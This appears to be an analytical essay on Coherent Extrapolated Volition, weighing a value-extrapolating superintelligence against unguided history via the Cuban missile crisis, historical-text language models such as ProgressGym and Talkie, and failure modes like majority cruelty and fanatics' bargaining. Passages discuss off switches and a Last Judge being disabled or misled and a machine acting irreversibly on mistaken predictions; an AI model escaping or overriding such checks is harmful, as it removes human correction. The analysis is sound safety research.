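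Kennedy's figure is up to fifty times Bundy's, although the two men sat in the same meetings. Part of the difference is that Kennedy was estimating the chance of war and Bundy the chance of nuclear war. But these figures are recollections of how dangerous the crisis felt, not calculations, and none of these men knew during the crisis about the torpedoes or the tactical weapons in Cuba. Foreign Affairs concludes that nothing learned since gives reason to lower Kennedy's estimate. The secret deal is some evidence for a lower one, since it shows that Kennedy was more willing to bargain than many of his advisers knew.

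Hellman tries to improve on these guesses by studying partial failures, as engineers do. Nobody had died in a crash of the supersonic airliner Concorde before July 2000, so its safety record looked perfect. But its tyres failed at between ten and a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than one failure in ten pierced a fuel tank, which is how the fatal crash began. We might likewise use near misses to learn about the risk of nuclear war, which has never happened.

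If the reports about B-59 are true, he thinks a 25 per cent chance that the crew would have used the torpedo is not unreasonable, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. This is a very rough method of estimation. He puts the risk of nuclear war in general at about 1 per cent a year, to within a factor of three or so. He thinks 10 per cent is too high because the world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence, and 0.1 per cent too low because it would mean getting through about fifteen crises like the Cuban one in a thousand years.

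Hellman also thinks the worst month of the crisis probably carried more than a tenth of the risk of those 66 years. If so, and if the risk averaged 1 per cent a year, the risk in that month was at least 6 per cent. But in an earlier paper he put the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent, a range as wide as the gap between Bundy's and Kennedy's estimates.

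### One history, two scores

Suppose that somebody could have switched on a CEV machine at the beginning of October 1962. Score a surviving world at 100 and a ruined one at 0, and let the chance of ruin be 20 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration. Expected history is then worth

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

Suppose also that CEV would have prevented the war but left people with slightly worse values than history did, so that its outcome is worth 90. The critic sees in hindsight that history was worth 100 and says that CEV would have been worse than doing nothing. But a person deciding at the beginning of October would have faced a choice between 90 with CEV and 80 without it, and should have chosen CEV.

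Unlike in the example of ten moral questions, luck here decides whether people survive, so removing the risk can make up for a real defect in what CEV produces. Whether it is enough depends on the odds. If the chance of ruin is below 10 per cent, the expected value of history is above 90 and the critic is right. That value was 99 if the chance of ruin was Bundy's one in 100, and between 50 and 67 if Kennedy's odds were correct.

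The critic might object that getting through the crisis was not just luck. Kennedy chose not to retaliate for Anderson's death, and he would probably be just as careful if he faced the same day again. This is a good reason to choose a lower figure for the risk. But Bernstein notes that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev really controlled the stray U-2 or B-59, so their caution could have done little about either. McNamara eventually concluded that leaders cannot manage such crises and have to avoid them.

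CEV would have had an easier task here than with slavery, because few people in any country wanted to die in a nuclear war. Fidel Castro did suggest that Khrushchev launch a nuclear strike first, but he did so because he was convinced the Americans were about to invade, and the machine could have prevented an invasion too.

The risk of ruin also matters for machines that start much earlier. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a book on extreme events, treats the chance of a war affecting all humanity as negligible before 1960 and considerably higher since. A critic who compares CEV seeded in 1750 with the Britain of 1833 can therefore ignore nuclear war, but one who compares it with today's world has to include the nuclear age in his average.

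### What survivors can know

The historian Martin Sherwin opens *One Step from Nuclear War* (2012) with an invented passage from a history of the "Cuban Missile War", in which more than 200 million North Americans died, along with at least twice as many people in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. If that war had happened, few historians would have survived to write about it.

If 20 of 100 versions of October 1962 ended in ruin, and historians were still at work in only two of those 20, then 82 versions would have historians. In 80 of those 82, or 98 per cent, the historians would report that the crisis ended peacefully. They would score their own history at 100 and might be glad that nobody built the machine, while the historians in the other two would wish that somebody had.

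Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this kind of selection makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes. They take an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in some period and leaves humanity a 10 per cent chance of surviving. If the chance of the eruption is *P* and the chance of surviving it is *Q*, the probability that survivors will find an eruption in their past is

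*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*) = 0.05 / 0.55,

or one in 11. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. For events that nobody could survive, they say, we should have no confidence at all in estimates based on the historical record. They are mainly concerned with natural disasters, and a nuclear war would probably leave some people alive, so the effect would be weaker there.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence that such events are rare. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations, and Jill, who lives on Mars and could have watched the Earth die. They know the same facts about Earth's past. Jill should clearly estimate the risk of eruptions from how often they have happened, and Thomas sees no reason for Jack to do otherwise just because he could not have seen a fatal one. If life has a chance *Q* of surviving each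 eruption, its chance of surviving *k* eruptions is *Qᵏ*, however likely eruptions were. So once Jack has counted the eruptions, his survival gives him no further evidence about how likely they are.

The figure of 5.5 therefore correctly describes what survivors will usually find if the chance is 50 per cent, but it does not follow that survivors should multiply what they find by 5.5. Thomas expects some dispute over how to treat evidence about who and where one is, but his argument looks right to the extent that Jack and Jill have the same evidence.

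However, his result requires a long record, and there has been only one Cuban missile crisis. Suppose we start out thinking the chance of ruin was equally likely to be Bundy's 1 per cent or the 50 per cent at the top of Kennedy's range. Our average estimate is then 25.5 per cent. The world's survival was about twice as likely if Bundy was right, so learning of it raises the probability that he was right from 50 to about 66 per cent and lowers our estimate of the risk to about 17 per cent. Expected history is then worth 83, still less than 90.

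The critic is mistaken whoever is right in this argument. Even if Jill estimated the risk perfectly from Mars, she would be wrong to score history at 100, because someone deciding at the beginning of October did not know that it would turn out well.

### The machine could fail too

Comparing 90 with 80 unfairly favoured CEV, because 90 is CEV's value if it works, while 80 is an average that includes history's failures. A machine powerful enough to prevent a nuclear war could also do irreversible harm if its builders got it wrong.

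Some failures would be harmless because the machine would stop, but others might be worse than extinction. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) wanted to know how many possible AIs close in design to a friendly one would be "worse-than-paperclipping". For example, a machine that got human values almost right might keep people alive in conditions they would hate.

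Let *C* be the value of CEV if it works, *H* the value of expected history and *F* the value of an irreversible failure. Let *s* be the chance of success and *f* the chance of irreversible failure, and suppose that otherwise the machine stops and does no harm. It is then better than history if

*s*(*C* − *H*) > *f*(*H* − *F*).

With *C* = 90, *H* = 80 and *F* = 0, success has to be more than eight times as likely as irreversible failure. If the machine never stops safely, so that it either works or fails for good, the chance of failure has to be below these limits:

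| Chance of ruin without CEV | Expected history | Limit if failure scores 0 | Limit if failure scores −100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 99 | CEV never better | CEV never better |
| 10% | 90 | CEV never better | CEV never better |
| 20% | 80 | 11% | 5% |
| 33% | 67 | 26% | 12% |
| 50% | 50 | 44% | 21% |

If failure scores −1,000, the limit in the 20 per cent case is below 1 per cent. This makes Yudkowsky's demand that the builders be extremely confident look reasonable.

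A world ruined by nuclear war might also deserve a score above 0, since survivors could rebuild. If it scores 30, the expected score of ordinary history rises to 86. To beat that, a machine whose failures score 0 must have less than about a 4 per cent chance of failing. The critic can fairly say that people might recover from a war but not from a machine that nobody can switch off.

Being able to stop safely makes a large difference. A machine that works half the time and otherwise fails irreversibly is worth only 45. If nine out of ten of those failures are safe stops, its value is

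0.5 × 90 + 0.45 × 80 + 0.05 × 0 = 81,

which is just better than history. A Last Judge could turn some disasters into safe stops, but a judge who is horrified by nearly every future would stop most of the successes as well.

We know even less about the machine's chance of failing than about the chance of war in 1962. Hellman at least had near misses to study, but nobody has tried to carry out CEV.

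Preventing a nuclear war does not require CEV. In the example, a machine that only stopped nuclear weapons from going off, and changed nothing else, would have scored 100. It could fail irreversibly too, but its builders would not have had to extrapolate anyone's volition. The crisis is therefore a good reason not to score history as though survival had been certain, but a much weaker reason to choose CEV.

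## Language models trained on the texts of past centuries

Nobody has run CEV. In the LessWrong discussion of February 2015, William_S suggested starting CEV from the values of an earlier age and checking partway whether it was approaching modern ones. This would be a useful check, because a builder who extrapolates only from living people has nothing to compare the result with.

In 2015 there was nothing to run such a test on, but language models have partly changed that. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text, and after further training it can answer questions. If all the text comes from before 1900, the answers should resemble what people wrote before 1900. No published work appears to have used such a model to test CEV or any other way of extrapolating what people would think after reflection. The closest project extrapolates historical trends.

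### Nine centuries in eighteen models

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that AI systems trained on present preferences would help make present moral mistakes permanent. They wanted AI to learn how moral views changed in the past, so that it could anticipate later changes.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text, nearly all of it English, dating from 1221 to 2022. The collection includes a thirteenth-century story about St Francis searching for the Lady Poverty, advice from 1491 on praying for a dying friend, and an 1804 letter to Thomas Jefferson. They then took Llama 3, a modern language model made by Meta, and trained it further on the text of one century at a time. Using two sizes of Llama for each of nine centuries, they made 18 models, each standing in for the people of its century. They had the resources to run their experiments only on the smaller size.

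A set of 5,104 questions, built up from existing questionnaires, measures each model's values. In one question, a student who has missed an assignment can either accept it or invent a family tragedy. The answers give each model a score on 19 dimensions, such as honesty and loyalty to one's group. Two models have a similarity close to 1 if their lists of 19 scores point in nearly the same direction.

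ProgressGym sets an AI system three tasks:

- *Follow*: keep up with people's values as they change from century to century.
- *Predict*: resemble the models of later centuries after seeing only the preferences of earlier ones. Resembling the most distant centuries earns the most.
- *Coevolve*: do the same when the simulated people also learn from the AI. The score depends on where their values end up.

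The simplest method retrains the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive, while the others extrapolate to predict later preferences. Suppose the seventeenth-century model preferred answer A to some question and the eighteenth-century model preferred answer B. If A counts as −1 and B as +1, a straight line through the two points gives +3 for the nineteenth century, which means a strong preference for B. A more elaborate version fits a curve to three centuries and predicts two centuries ahead.

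Qiu and colleagues combined these methods with two standard techniques for training a model on preferences. One, called RLHF, first trains a separate model to score answers, and the other, called DPO, does without it. With DPO, and with each century's training building on the last, the scores were:

| Method | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
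| Match the current century | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Straight line, one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Curve, two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Simple matching, which makes no predictions, therefore did best on the prediction task. With RLHF, though, extrapolation did help. The curve's best score on that task was 29.49, compared with 23.25 for simple matching. But RLHF sometimes damaged a model so badly that it could no longer answer questions, and each such failure scored zero. The curve may have scored higher mainly because it led to fewer of these failures. Qiu and colleagues call all these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

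Even if the curve had clearly won, we would have learned little about CEV, because extending a trend is not what Yudkowsky means by extrapolation. Nobody in ProgressGym learns a fact, hears an argument or wishes to be a better person. In the third task the simulated people do move forward, but only because the program trains them on the next century's answers. Qiu and colleagues also admit that their approach has trouble with entirely new moral ideas, since a trend can only strengthen or weaken a preference that already exists. They mention, but did not build, an alternative much closer to CEV in which AI systems would reason about moral philosophy.

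The medieval models may also reflect modern ideas. Llama 3 was trained on a great deal of modern text before it was trained on any from the thirteenth century. Another modern model cleaned up the old texts, with instructions to translate old or foreign language into modern English. When asked about God and the king, the larger thirteenth-century model answered that God is the ultimate ruler, but added that "in many monarchies" the king is often considered God's appointee, which is an unlikely way for a subject of Henry III to put it.

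Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found a similar problem with style. When they trained modern models further on period prose, the output could fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real historical writing. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that researchers may have to train models on period prose from the start.

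### Models that have never read a modern page

Several groups have now trained language models on the texts of past centuries. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented Talkie, a model trained only on text published before 1931, in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It was trained on 260 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), while the whole ProgressGym corpus probably comes to about 10 billion. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

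*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a language model whose training text stops at 1913, and tests whether the cut-off holds. The test measures how improbable each model rates 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Models with a historical cut-off rated events after it as more improbable, while a modern Llama model's ratings changed little across the whole period.

Models exist in other languages too. *Edo-Cutoff LLM* describes a Japanese model trained on books from before 1868. The model lacks the knowledge that the earth goes round the sun. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918. The paper also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946.

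*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) seems to come closest to testing the moral views of such a model. The researchers turned twelve questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences. One, from 1936, asked whether a married woman should earn money if her husband can support her. Talkie and gpt-5.5, a recent OpenAI model, each completed the sentences with a verdict and a reason, and participants who had talked to one of the models tried to predict its answers. The researchers chose the twelve questions from about 420 candidates, looking for ones that mattered in both periods, so the answers are not a fair sample of the moral views of 1930. They also warn that talking to such a model cannot establish what people of the time believed.

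Yakura and colleagues studied how talking to Talkie affected people today. They collected the answers Talkie gave, not the answers it would give after learning more.

### What a test of reflection could show

An experimenter could ask a model whose training texts stop at 1913 about married women having jobs, give it facts it lacked and the best arguments on both sides, let several copies discuss them, and ask again. Repeating this with the facts and arguments in different orders would show how much the order affects its answers, which was Marcello's worry about extrapolating a single person.

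If the model's answers shifted in the same direction every time, we would have some evidence that people in 1913 could have reached a later view by learning and arguing, without living through two world wars. If the answers just followed whichever argument came last, the method would be worthless as an extrapolation, and it would be much better to find that out from a small model than from a machine that controls the world.

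The arguments would have to be chosen carefully. If they all came from books written after 1913, they would already reflect the answer that history reached. Arguments from a present-day model might not be neutral either. *Token and Taboo* raises the worry that training models to be harmless by current norms makes them worse at questioning moral taboos. The existing historical models may also be unable to reflect for long. Yakura and colleagues kept their main task short partly because Talkie is worse than current models at staying coherent in a long conversation.

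Even a much better model would know only what people wrote down and later generations kept. About two-thirds of the characters in the ProgressGym text come from a collection of legal documents. Talkie learned from books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law, and the makers of the Edo model deliberately chose texts that an educated person would have read. CEV seeded in 1750 would have counted every captive on a slave ship, but a model trained on the English texts of 1750 would mostly repeat the opinions of people who could write, including the ships' owners. An experimenter could give more weight to letters, petitions and court testimony from poorer people, but somebody else often wrote these down, and most people left nothing at all.

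Continuing a text is also different from thinking as a person does. A model's output might abandon a position after an argument only because characters in novels often do, or maintain it because newspaper editors rarely admit defeat. Brisbane, the slaveholding minister, eventually freed his slaves, but a model trained on his editorials defending slavery would probably have produced more proslavery editorials. We would want to know what he was thinking while he wrote them, and the text may contain very little of that. CEV requires a detailed model of each person's mind, and a summary of many people's writing can't replace that.

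A model's failure to reach the later view would be only weak evidence against CEV, since a real extrapolation might succeed where the imitation failed. Success would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have reached that view for reasons that would never have persuaded anyone alive in 1913.

### Closeness to modern values

William_S would have counted movement towards modern values as success, and the ProgressGym prediction task similarly rewards resemblance to later centuries. Both assume that history went right, but people tend to favour the history that shaped them.

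In the earlier example of moral questions settled by coin toss, even a perfectly sound extrapolation from century 2 would match century 6 on only four of the six settled questions on average. If a method matched all six every time, the most likely explanation would be that it had already seen the answers. A medieval model built on Llama 3 might likewise approach modern values because Llama 3 was trained on modern text, and this would raise its score.

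Modern people's opinions of the past are not settled either. Yakura and colleagues asked their 240 participants how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. Before meeting Talkie, the participants assigned to it rated people a century ago at about 5.5 out of 7 and people today at about 4.7. After a session that typically lasted 22 minutes, they rated people a century ago at about 4.7 as well. Participants who talked to gpt-5.5 instead changed their ratings much less. If one short session can do this, modern judges' verdict on an extrapolation may depend a good deal on what they happened to read recently.

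### Trying methods until one works

To extrapolate from a language model trained on texts up to 1800, an experimenter has to decide which facts to supply, how long copies of the model should argue and how to combine their answers. Anyone who tries enough combinations will eventually find one that yields answers in favor of abolishing slavery and giving women the vote. The experimenter may then believe that this method is good, when all he has found is a method that yields views he already holds.

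The builders of CEV would face the same temptation if they could change the method whenever they disliked its predicted outcome. Suppose a worthless method has a one in five chance of producing an answer they like. The chance that at least one of three such methods will do so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. With ten methods it is 89 per cent. A Last Judge doesn't remove the problem, because the builders can keep revising the method until he approves the outcome.

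In ProgressGym, Qiu and colleagues noticed that scores rose or fell steadily as the extrapolation became more elaborate in 7 of 10 comparisons, where chance alone would give about 3. They calculated that chance would produce such a pattern roughly 2 per cent of the time, but warned that the calculation was not rigorous because they had found the pattern in the same results they used to test it.

### A better test

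Before they see any results, the experimenters should write down the whole method, including the facts, the arguments, the number of rounds and the scoring. If they need to adjust it, they can do so on one historical model and reserve the others for the final test. Yakura and colleagues registered the plan of their experiment in advance, so this is not an unusual requirement.

They should also start from several dates. The Ranke-4B family would let them apply the same method to 1913 and later years up to 1946, although models with cutoffs so close together share most of their training text. The Polish and Japanese models would add societies that read different books. Studying the abolition of slavery would require a model whose training text stops at about 1750, and that model would have far less to learn from.

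At least one of the periods should be one when values got worse by almost anybody's standard. A method that only imitates history will reproduce that decline too. One that works by reflection should sometimes diverge from it, but scoring methods by how closely they match what happened next would penalize the divergence.

So the experimenters need more than one standard. They can measure closeness to later values, as long as they also report the score of a baseline that changes nothing, since that baseline beat the extrapolation methods on ProgressGym's prediction task under DPO. They could also check whether the model drops beliefs that its own period had the evidence to reject, and whether its answers stay the same when the arguments come in a different order.

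Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, suggests a standard that does not assume modern values are correct. He imagines describing each culture by 26 values, each between −1 and +1. If values change at random, no position should be hard to leave and no trend should last. If there is a best position on some question, say +0.8, then cultures that start near it should stay there, and those that start at −0.6 should slowly move towards it. Testing this would require a survey of many cultures over centuries, which he admits would be difficult to do well. If such positions exist, experimenters could check whether extrapolations also move towards them. However, a position could also attract cultures because it makes them rich or helps them win wars, so this standard should not be the only one either.

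The most useful comparison may be between the models' extrapolated answers. If models from 1868 Japan, 1913 England and 1946 gave nearly the same ones, Caleiro's guess that only a small part of CEV's result depends on the era would look reasonable, and nobody would have to judge whether the answers were right. But the models all work in similar ways and would be given the same arguments, which might make their answers converge whatever texts they were trained on. The experimenters could check for this by including a few models trained to express arbitrary moral views that no society has held. If those models also gave the same answers, the agreement would have come from the method.

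## A majority that votes for cruelty

CEV could work as designed and still lead to something horrible. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky supposes that only 20 per cent of humanity is nice, or would become nice on reflection, and that the other 80 per cent are selfish. The selfish majority would not vote to harm themselves, but they might agree that anyone who owns computing power can do whatever he likes with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. This rule does no harm to the voters unless they care about fairness, so it passes. The majority might also vote to leave the other 20 per cent out of the extrapolation, or to make sure that minority grows up selfish too.

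Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility". He thinks it unlikely, because the wish to be a better person seems to exist in every culture, but he admits that this is only an intuition and worthless as evidence. He suggests that love has an advantage over hatred when a machine combines people's wishes. The wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who both loved everyone, add up. This doesn't help much here, because the 80 per cent hate nobody, and their shared wish to do as they please with their computers also adds up.

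The 20 per cent would object strongly, and under Yudkowsky's first set of rules a strong minority can block a weak majority. But he made those rules optional so that a large enough majority could rewrite the whole procedure. In Arbital's version, the selfish share is raised to 90 per cent, and these people would enjoy absolute power so much that no minority could outweigh them.

### Why the design does not forbid it

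Christian Rovner, whose questions appear at the end of the 2004 paper, was uneasy about this because he felt that some things are wrong however many people vote for them. Yudkowsky answered that a machine can find people's inalienable rights only in human minds. He said that if the programmers wrote in the rights they believed in, they would be taking over the world, just as al-Qaeda programmers would be if they wrote in theirs. He expected that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would add a bill of rights of its own, perhaps a permanent one.

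Rovner would have preferred a machine that gave each person power only over himself. Yudkowsky refused to start there, because people could vote to switch from a collective procedure to an individual one but would have no way to switch back. He also worried about infants. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human, so a machine that extrapolated only the baby's own mind might turn it into something else entirely, whatever its parents wanted.

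These are good reasons not to write a long list of rights into the machine, but they are less convincing against a single ban on torture. Yudkowsky may well be wrong about three rights in ten, but he is much less likely to be wrong about that one, and mistakenly forbidding torture would do far less harm than mistakenly permitting it. He could reply that the builders would have to define "torture" and "mind" correctly on the first attempt, and that the al-Qaeda programmers are just as sure of their own exceptions.

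### Stopping the machine without steering it

Yudkowsky allows the programmers to refuse. He writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". They can vote to shut the machine down or leave that decision to a Last Judge. They may then try again with a different starting point, such as an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilisation of the nicest 1 per cent of people. He allows them about three attempts, because builders who go through sixteen versions looking for one they like are choosing the future themselves.

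Arbital describes a more elaborate check. The machine first extrapolates everyone. It then extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, and they can approve or reject the first result but not amend it. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote again, and if they reject this result too, the machine shuts down. Yudkowsky thinks nobody could fairly complain about the exclusion, because it removes only those who would have done the same to others.

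The check works if the contributors are nice, but if they are typical of humanity in the 80/20 case, four out of five will be happy with the cruel rule. The check also doesn't compare the result with doing nothing. The machine is supposed to keep the contributors from thinking about what might follow a rejection, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. They could therefore approve a future that was moderately worse than unguided history.

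### The argument from the option of doing nothing

A defender of CEV can use its power to shut itself down to argue that it cannot fail Goetz's test at all. The argument has three premises:

1. Leaving history alone is one of the machine's options.
2. The machine ranks its options by humanity's extrapolated values.
3. It correctly predicts what each option would lead to.

It follows that the machine will interfere only if interfering is at least as good, by those values, as leaving history alone. If V(*x*) is the expected value of option *x* by humanity's extrapolated values, *a* is the option the machine chooses and *n* is leaving history alone, then

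V(*a*) ≥ V(*n*).

This is the strongest defence against the history test, because it applies to every seeding date and doesn't require a guess about what CEV would do. If a machine in an ancient Greek city could only have made things worse, as judged by the Greeks' extrapolated values, it would have switched itself off. The argument doesn't guarantee that CEV would do at least as well as actual history, since a machine running in October 1962 could not have known that the missile crisis would end well.

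The first premise is nearly true. After the machine shuts down, people still know that such a machine is possible, and its builders know how to make another, so the world is not quite as it would have been without the machine. We can ignore this difference for an imaginary machine in antiquity.

The second premise is harder to satisfy, because a group of people may have no consistent ranking of the options. Suppose humanity consists of three equal groups, and the machine can leave history alone, cure diseases and withdraw, or reorganise society.

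| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cure diseases | Leave history alone | Reorganise society |
| B | Leave history alone | Reorganise society | Cure diseases |
| C | Reorganise society | Cure diseases | Leave history alone |

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer curing diseases to leaving history alone, two-thirds prefer leaving history alone to reorganising society, and two-thirds prefer reorganising society to curing diseases. Whichever option the machine chooses, a majority would have preferred another. If it reorganises society, for example, two-thirds of people would rather it had left history alone.

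Yudkowsky's machine should not act when people disagree this much. But it may still do harm if it carries out each wish people agree on, as it might have in 1750 by keeping the slaveholders alive, so the argument works only if the machine compares whole futures. Yudkowsky also guesses that people would want CEV to look for a good enough solution rather than the best one. If so, "good enough" must mean at least as good as leaving history alone.

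The third premise matters most in practice. Suppose that leaving history alone scores 0 and the machine considers ten plans, each of which would really score −1. Its prediction for each plan is wrong by 2, and is equally likely to be too high or too low, so every plan looks like either +1 or −3. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan looks better than doing nothing is

1 − (½)¹⁰,

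or more than 99.9 per cent. The machine will almost certainly act, and it will make things worse. A machine that knew how unreliable its predictions were could allow for this and leave history alone. The danger comes from errors it does not know about, such as a mistake in working out what people would value. If the act is irreversible, nobody can correct such a mistake later.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only when the outcome is judged by humanity's extrapolated values. In the 80/20 case, the machine perfectly predicts both its own future and the one in which it leaves history alone, and it chooses the cruel one because the majority prefers it. The 20 per cent can agree with every step of the argument and still say that CEV was worse than doing nothing, because the answer depends on who is judging, as it did with the American of 1800.

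The 20 per cent might be in danger even without the machine, because the same selfish people would be alive and some of them would one day own powerful computers. But those people would have to get their way gradually, and their opponents could campaign, organise boycotts and rebel, as the opponents of slavery did. CEV would give the majority what it wanted before anyone could resist.

The British public turned against the slave trade quickly, which also gives some reason to think the case unlikely. The 80 per cent would have to know everything about the minds in the computers, think about them for as long as they liked and still not care.

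### Animals and minds that do not exist yet

Adrià Moret argued in 2023 that CEV is unsafe for animals and for conscious computer programs because it extrapolates only human beings. Moret compares it with a version that extrapolates only men. Perhaps men would treat women's interests as equal to their own after enough reflection, but few people would want to build a machine that depended on it. We have even less reason to trust a machine that extrapolates only humans to protect animals, because humans already keep animals in factory farms.

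Moret worries mainly about how much suffering such a machine could cause. Its owners might spread wildlife to other planets because they found nature beautiful, although the lives of many wild animals may contain more suffering than pleasure. They might run detailed simulations of evolution or human history, full of minds that suffer. The machine itself might create programs that help with its work but can feel pain. Moret would therefore extrapolate the volition of every sentient being, but accepts that other considerations might outweigh the reasons for doing so.

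Arbital gives several reasons for extrapolating only humans. If people would care about animals after reflection, CEV will protect animals anyway. If they would not, Yudkowsky thinks it was probably a mistake to insist on protecting animals in advance. Extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes, such as ruling over other animals and making them suffer. Most people would gain little from hurting animals once they had a superintelligence to provide for them, so a small minority who felt strongly should be able to prevent it.

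The last of these is the most persuasive, at least for farm animals. The first two don't answer Moret, who worries about what happens if people would not care. Yudkowsky adds that animals, unlike people, cannot withdraw their support from the project. This explains why builders might leave animals out, but it doesn't protect them.

Moret compares CEV with a wider version of CEV, not with doing nothing. Unguided history has been very bad for farm animals, and a CEV in which a determined minority could end factory farming would be a great improvement for them. CEV compares less favourably with unguided history if we include minds that do not exist yet, because a superintelligence could create far more of them, much sooner, than people could alone.

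### Fanatics at the bargaining table

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) shows how a tiny minority could also bring about a terrible result under a version of CEV that borrows Bostrom's idea of a parliament. Each person has a delegate who perfectly represents their extrapolated interests, and the delegates negotiate about what the machine should do. They have to bargain as though a lottery would settle the vote, so that even one delegate's vote has some chance of deciding everything. The lottery is meant to protect minorities, since without it any narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

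Suppose that 1 per cent of people are fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer. For the other 99 per cent, let a good future score 1, nothing at all score 0 and the worst punishment the machine can invent score −100. If they fail to reach a deal and the lottery decides, their expected score is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The non-fanatics should therefore accept a deal that gives them nothing and the fanatics everything. If the worst punishment scores −10,000, their expected score falls to about −99, and they should agree to a guaranteed punishment of −98 to avoid the lottery. The more terrible the punishment the fanatics want, the more the others will give up to avoid it. In Cederborg's example, the heretics' delegates vote for a future in which the machine creates enormous numbers of minds for each heretic to care about and then torments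 those minds. Cederborg considers this far worse than extinction.

In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use the lottery. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably notice the problem was not smart enough to carry out CEV, and that this might include him.

The delegates bargain rationally, and the deal is better for everyone than the lottery. The deal is still a disaster because the lottery is much worse than doing nothing. If the machine shut down when talks failed, the 99 per cent could refuse any deal that scored below 0, and the fanatics would have nothing to threaten them with.

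One commenter on Cederborg's post thought that nobody would still want eternal torture after proper reflection. Cederborg answered that the bargaining gives the greatest advantage to whoever most wants to hurt others, whether or not that person is religious. Someone who wanted everyone else punished, but would accept extra galaxies instead, would get more galaxies the crueller he was. Another commenter pointed out that powerful countries would sooner use force than accept such terms. Cederborg agreed that this version of CEV now has little chance of adoption, but he was troubled that its flaw had gone unnoticed for years.

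Cederborg thinks the problem is more fundamental than the lottery, because any machine that does what a group wants will adopt other people's wishes about you, and among billions of people you will have almost no influence over which wishes it adopts. When he developed this argument in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), someone replied that the builders of such a machine would rather align it with their own goals than with everyone's. Cederborg hoped this was right but did not think it was safe to rely on.

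His wider claim is less well supported than his example. In ordinary history, too, billions of people have wishes about you that you cannot control, although they have much less power to carry them out. Whether CEV would be more dangerous depends on how many people would still want to hurt others after reflection, and on how easily the rest could stop them. The example shows that, under one bargaining rule, the rest would have to give up a great deal to stop them.

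### A judge who says yes

A Last Judge should be able to reject the fanatics' future at a glance. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023), Cederborg argues that builders should not count on this safeguard. The off switch might not work. Reckless builders might remove it because they could find nothing wrong with their plan. If it kept stopping the machine, even sensible builders might decide it was faulty and disable it, fearing that a rival was about to launch something worse.

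Cederborg also considers a judge whom the machine has extrapolated. Suppose the builders misunderstand what a human mind is, and the extrapolation produces something that only resembles the person they chose. This mind understands that the plan is terrible, but it knows that it is not human, feels that it has no right to overrule humans, and lets the plan go ahead. The original person would have objected if he had understood the plan well enough to see what was wrong with it.

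Requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of how the builders extrapolated him would not help, because the requirement favours minds that approve of the procedure that produced them. If the same mistake affects both the judge and the rest of CEV, the requirement may exclude the minds that would have noticed it.

This objection applies to the contributors' vote described by Arbital, since the machine extrapolates the contributors too, but not to Yudkowsky's original Last Judge, who is a living person. Cederborg does not oppose having a judge. He compares one to a seat belt, which is useful unless the driver believes it makes crashing safe.

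### A veto for each person

The builders could require that CEV turn out no worse than doing nothing, but they would have to decide for whom. If the condition has to hold only for humanity on average, the machine can ruin a few people as long as the rest gain enough. A stricter condition would require that each living person do at least as well, by their own extrapolated values, as they would under unguided history, which would in effect give everyone a veto.

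Giving each person a veto would prevent both the fanatics' bargain and the cruel rule. The heretics would veto their own punishment, and anyone among the 20 per cent who thought the torture of new minds worse than ordinary history could veto that. Animals and future minds would have no veto, but a single person who cared enough about them could protect them. People not yet born could hardly have one, because what the machine does would affect who is born.

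If any one person could veto its actions, the machine might never be able to do anything. Suppose each person independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to a given action. Among eight billion people, the chance that nobody would object is about 1 in 3,000. In 1750, a single slaveholder could have stopped the machine from freeing the slaves. The machine might have bought his consent, as Parliament later paid the owners, but only if he cared more about money than about being a master.

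A fanatic might reject a merciful machine whatever he was offered in return, even though it would seem to leave him no worse off than ordinary history, in which heretics already go unpunished. He may think it far worse for a wicked machine to rule the world than for heretics to go free, and he would call any machine that spared them wicked. Cederborg expects that among billions of people there will always be somebody like this. His critics answer that reflection might change such a person's mind, but it would have to change the mind of every such fanatic.

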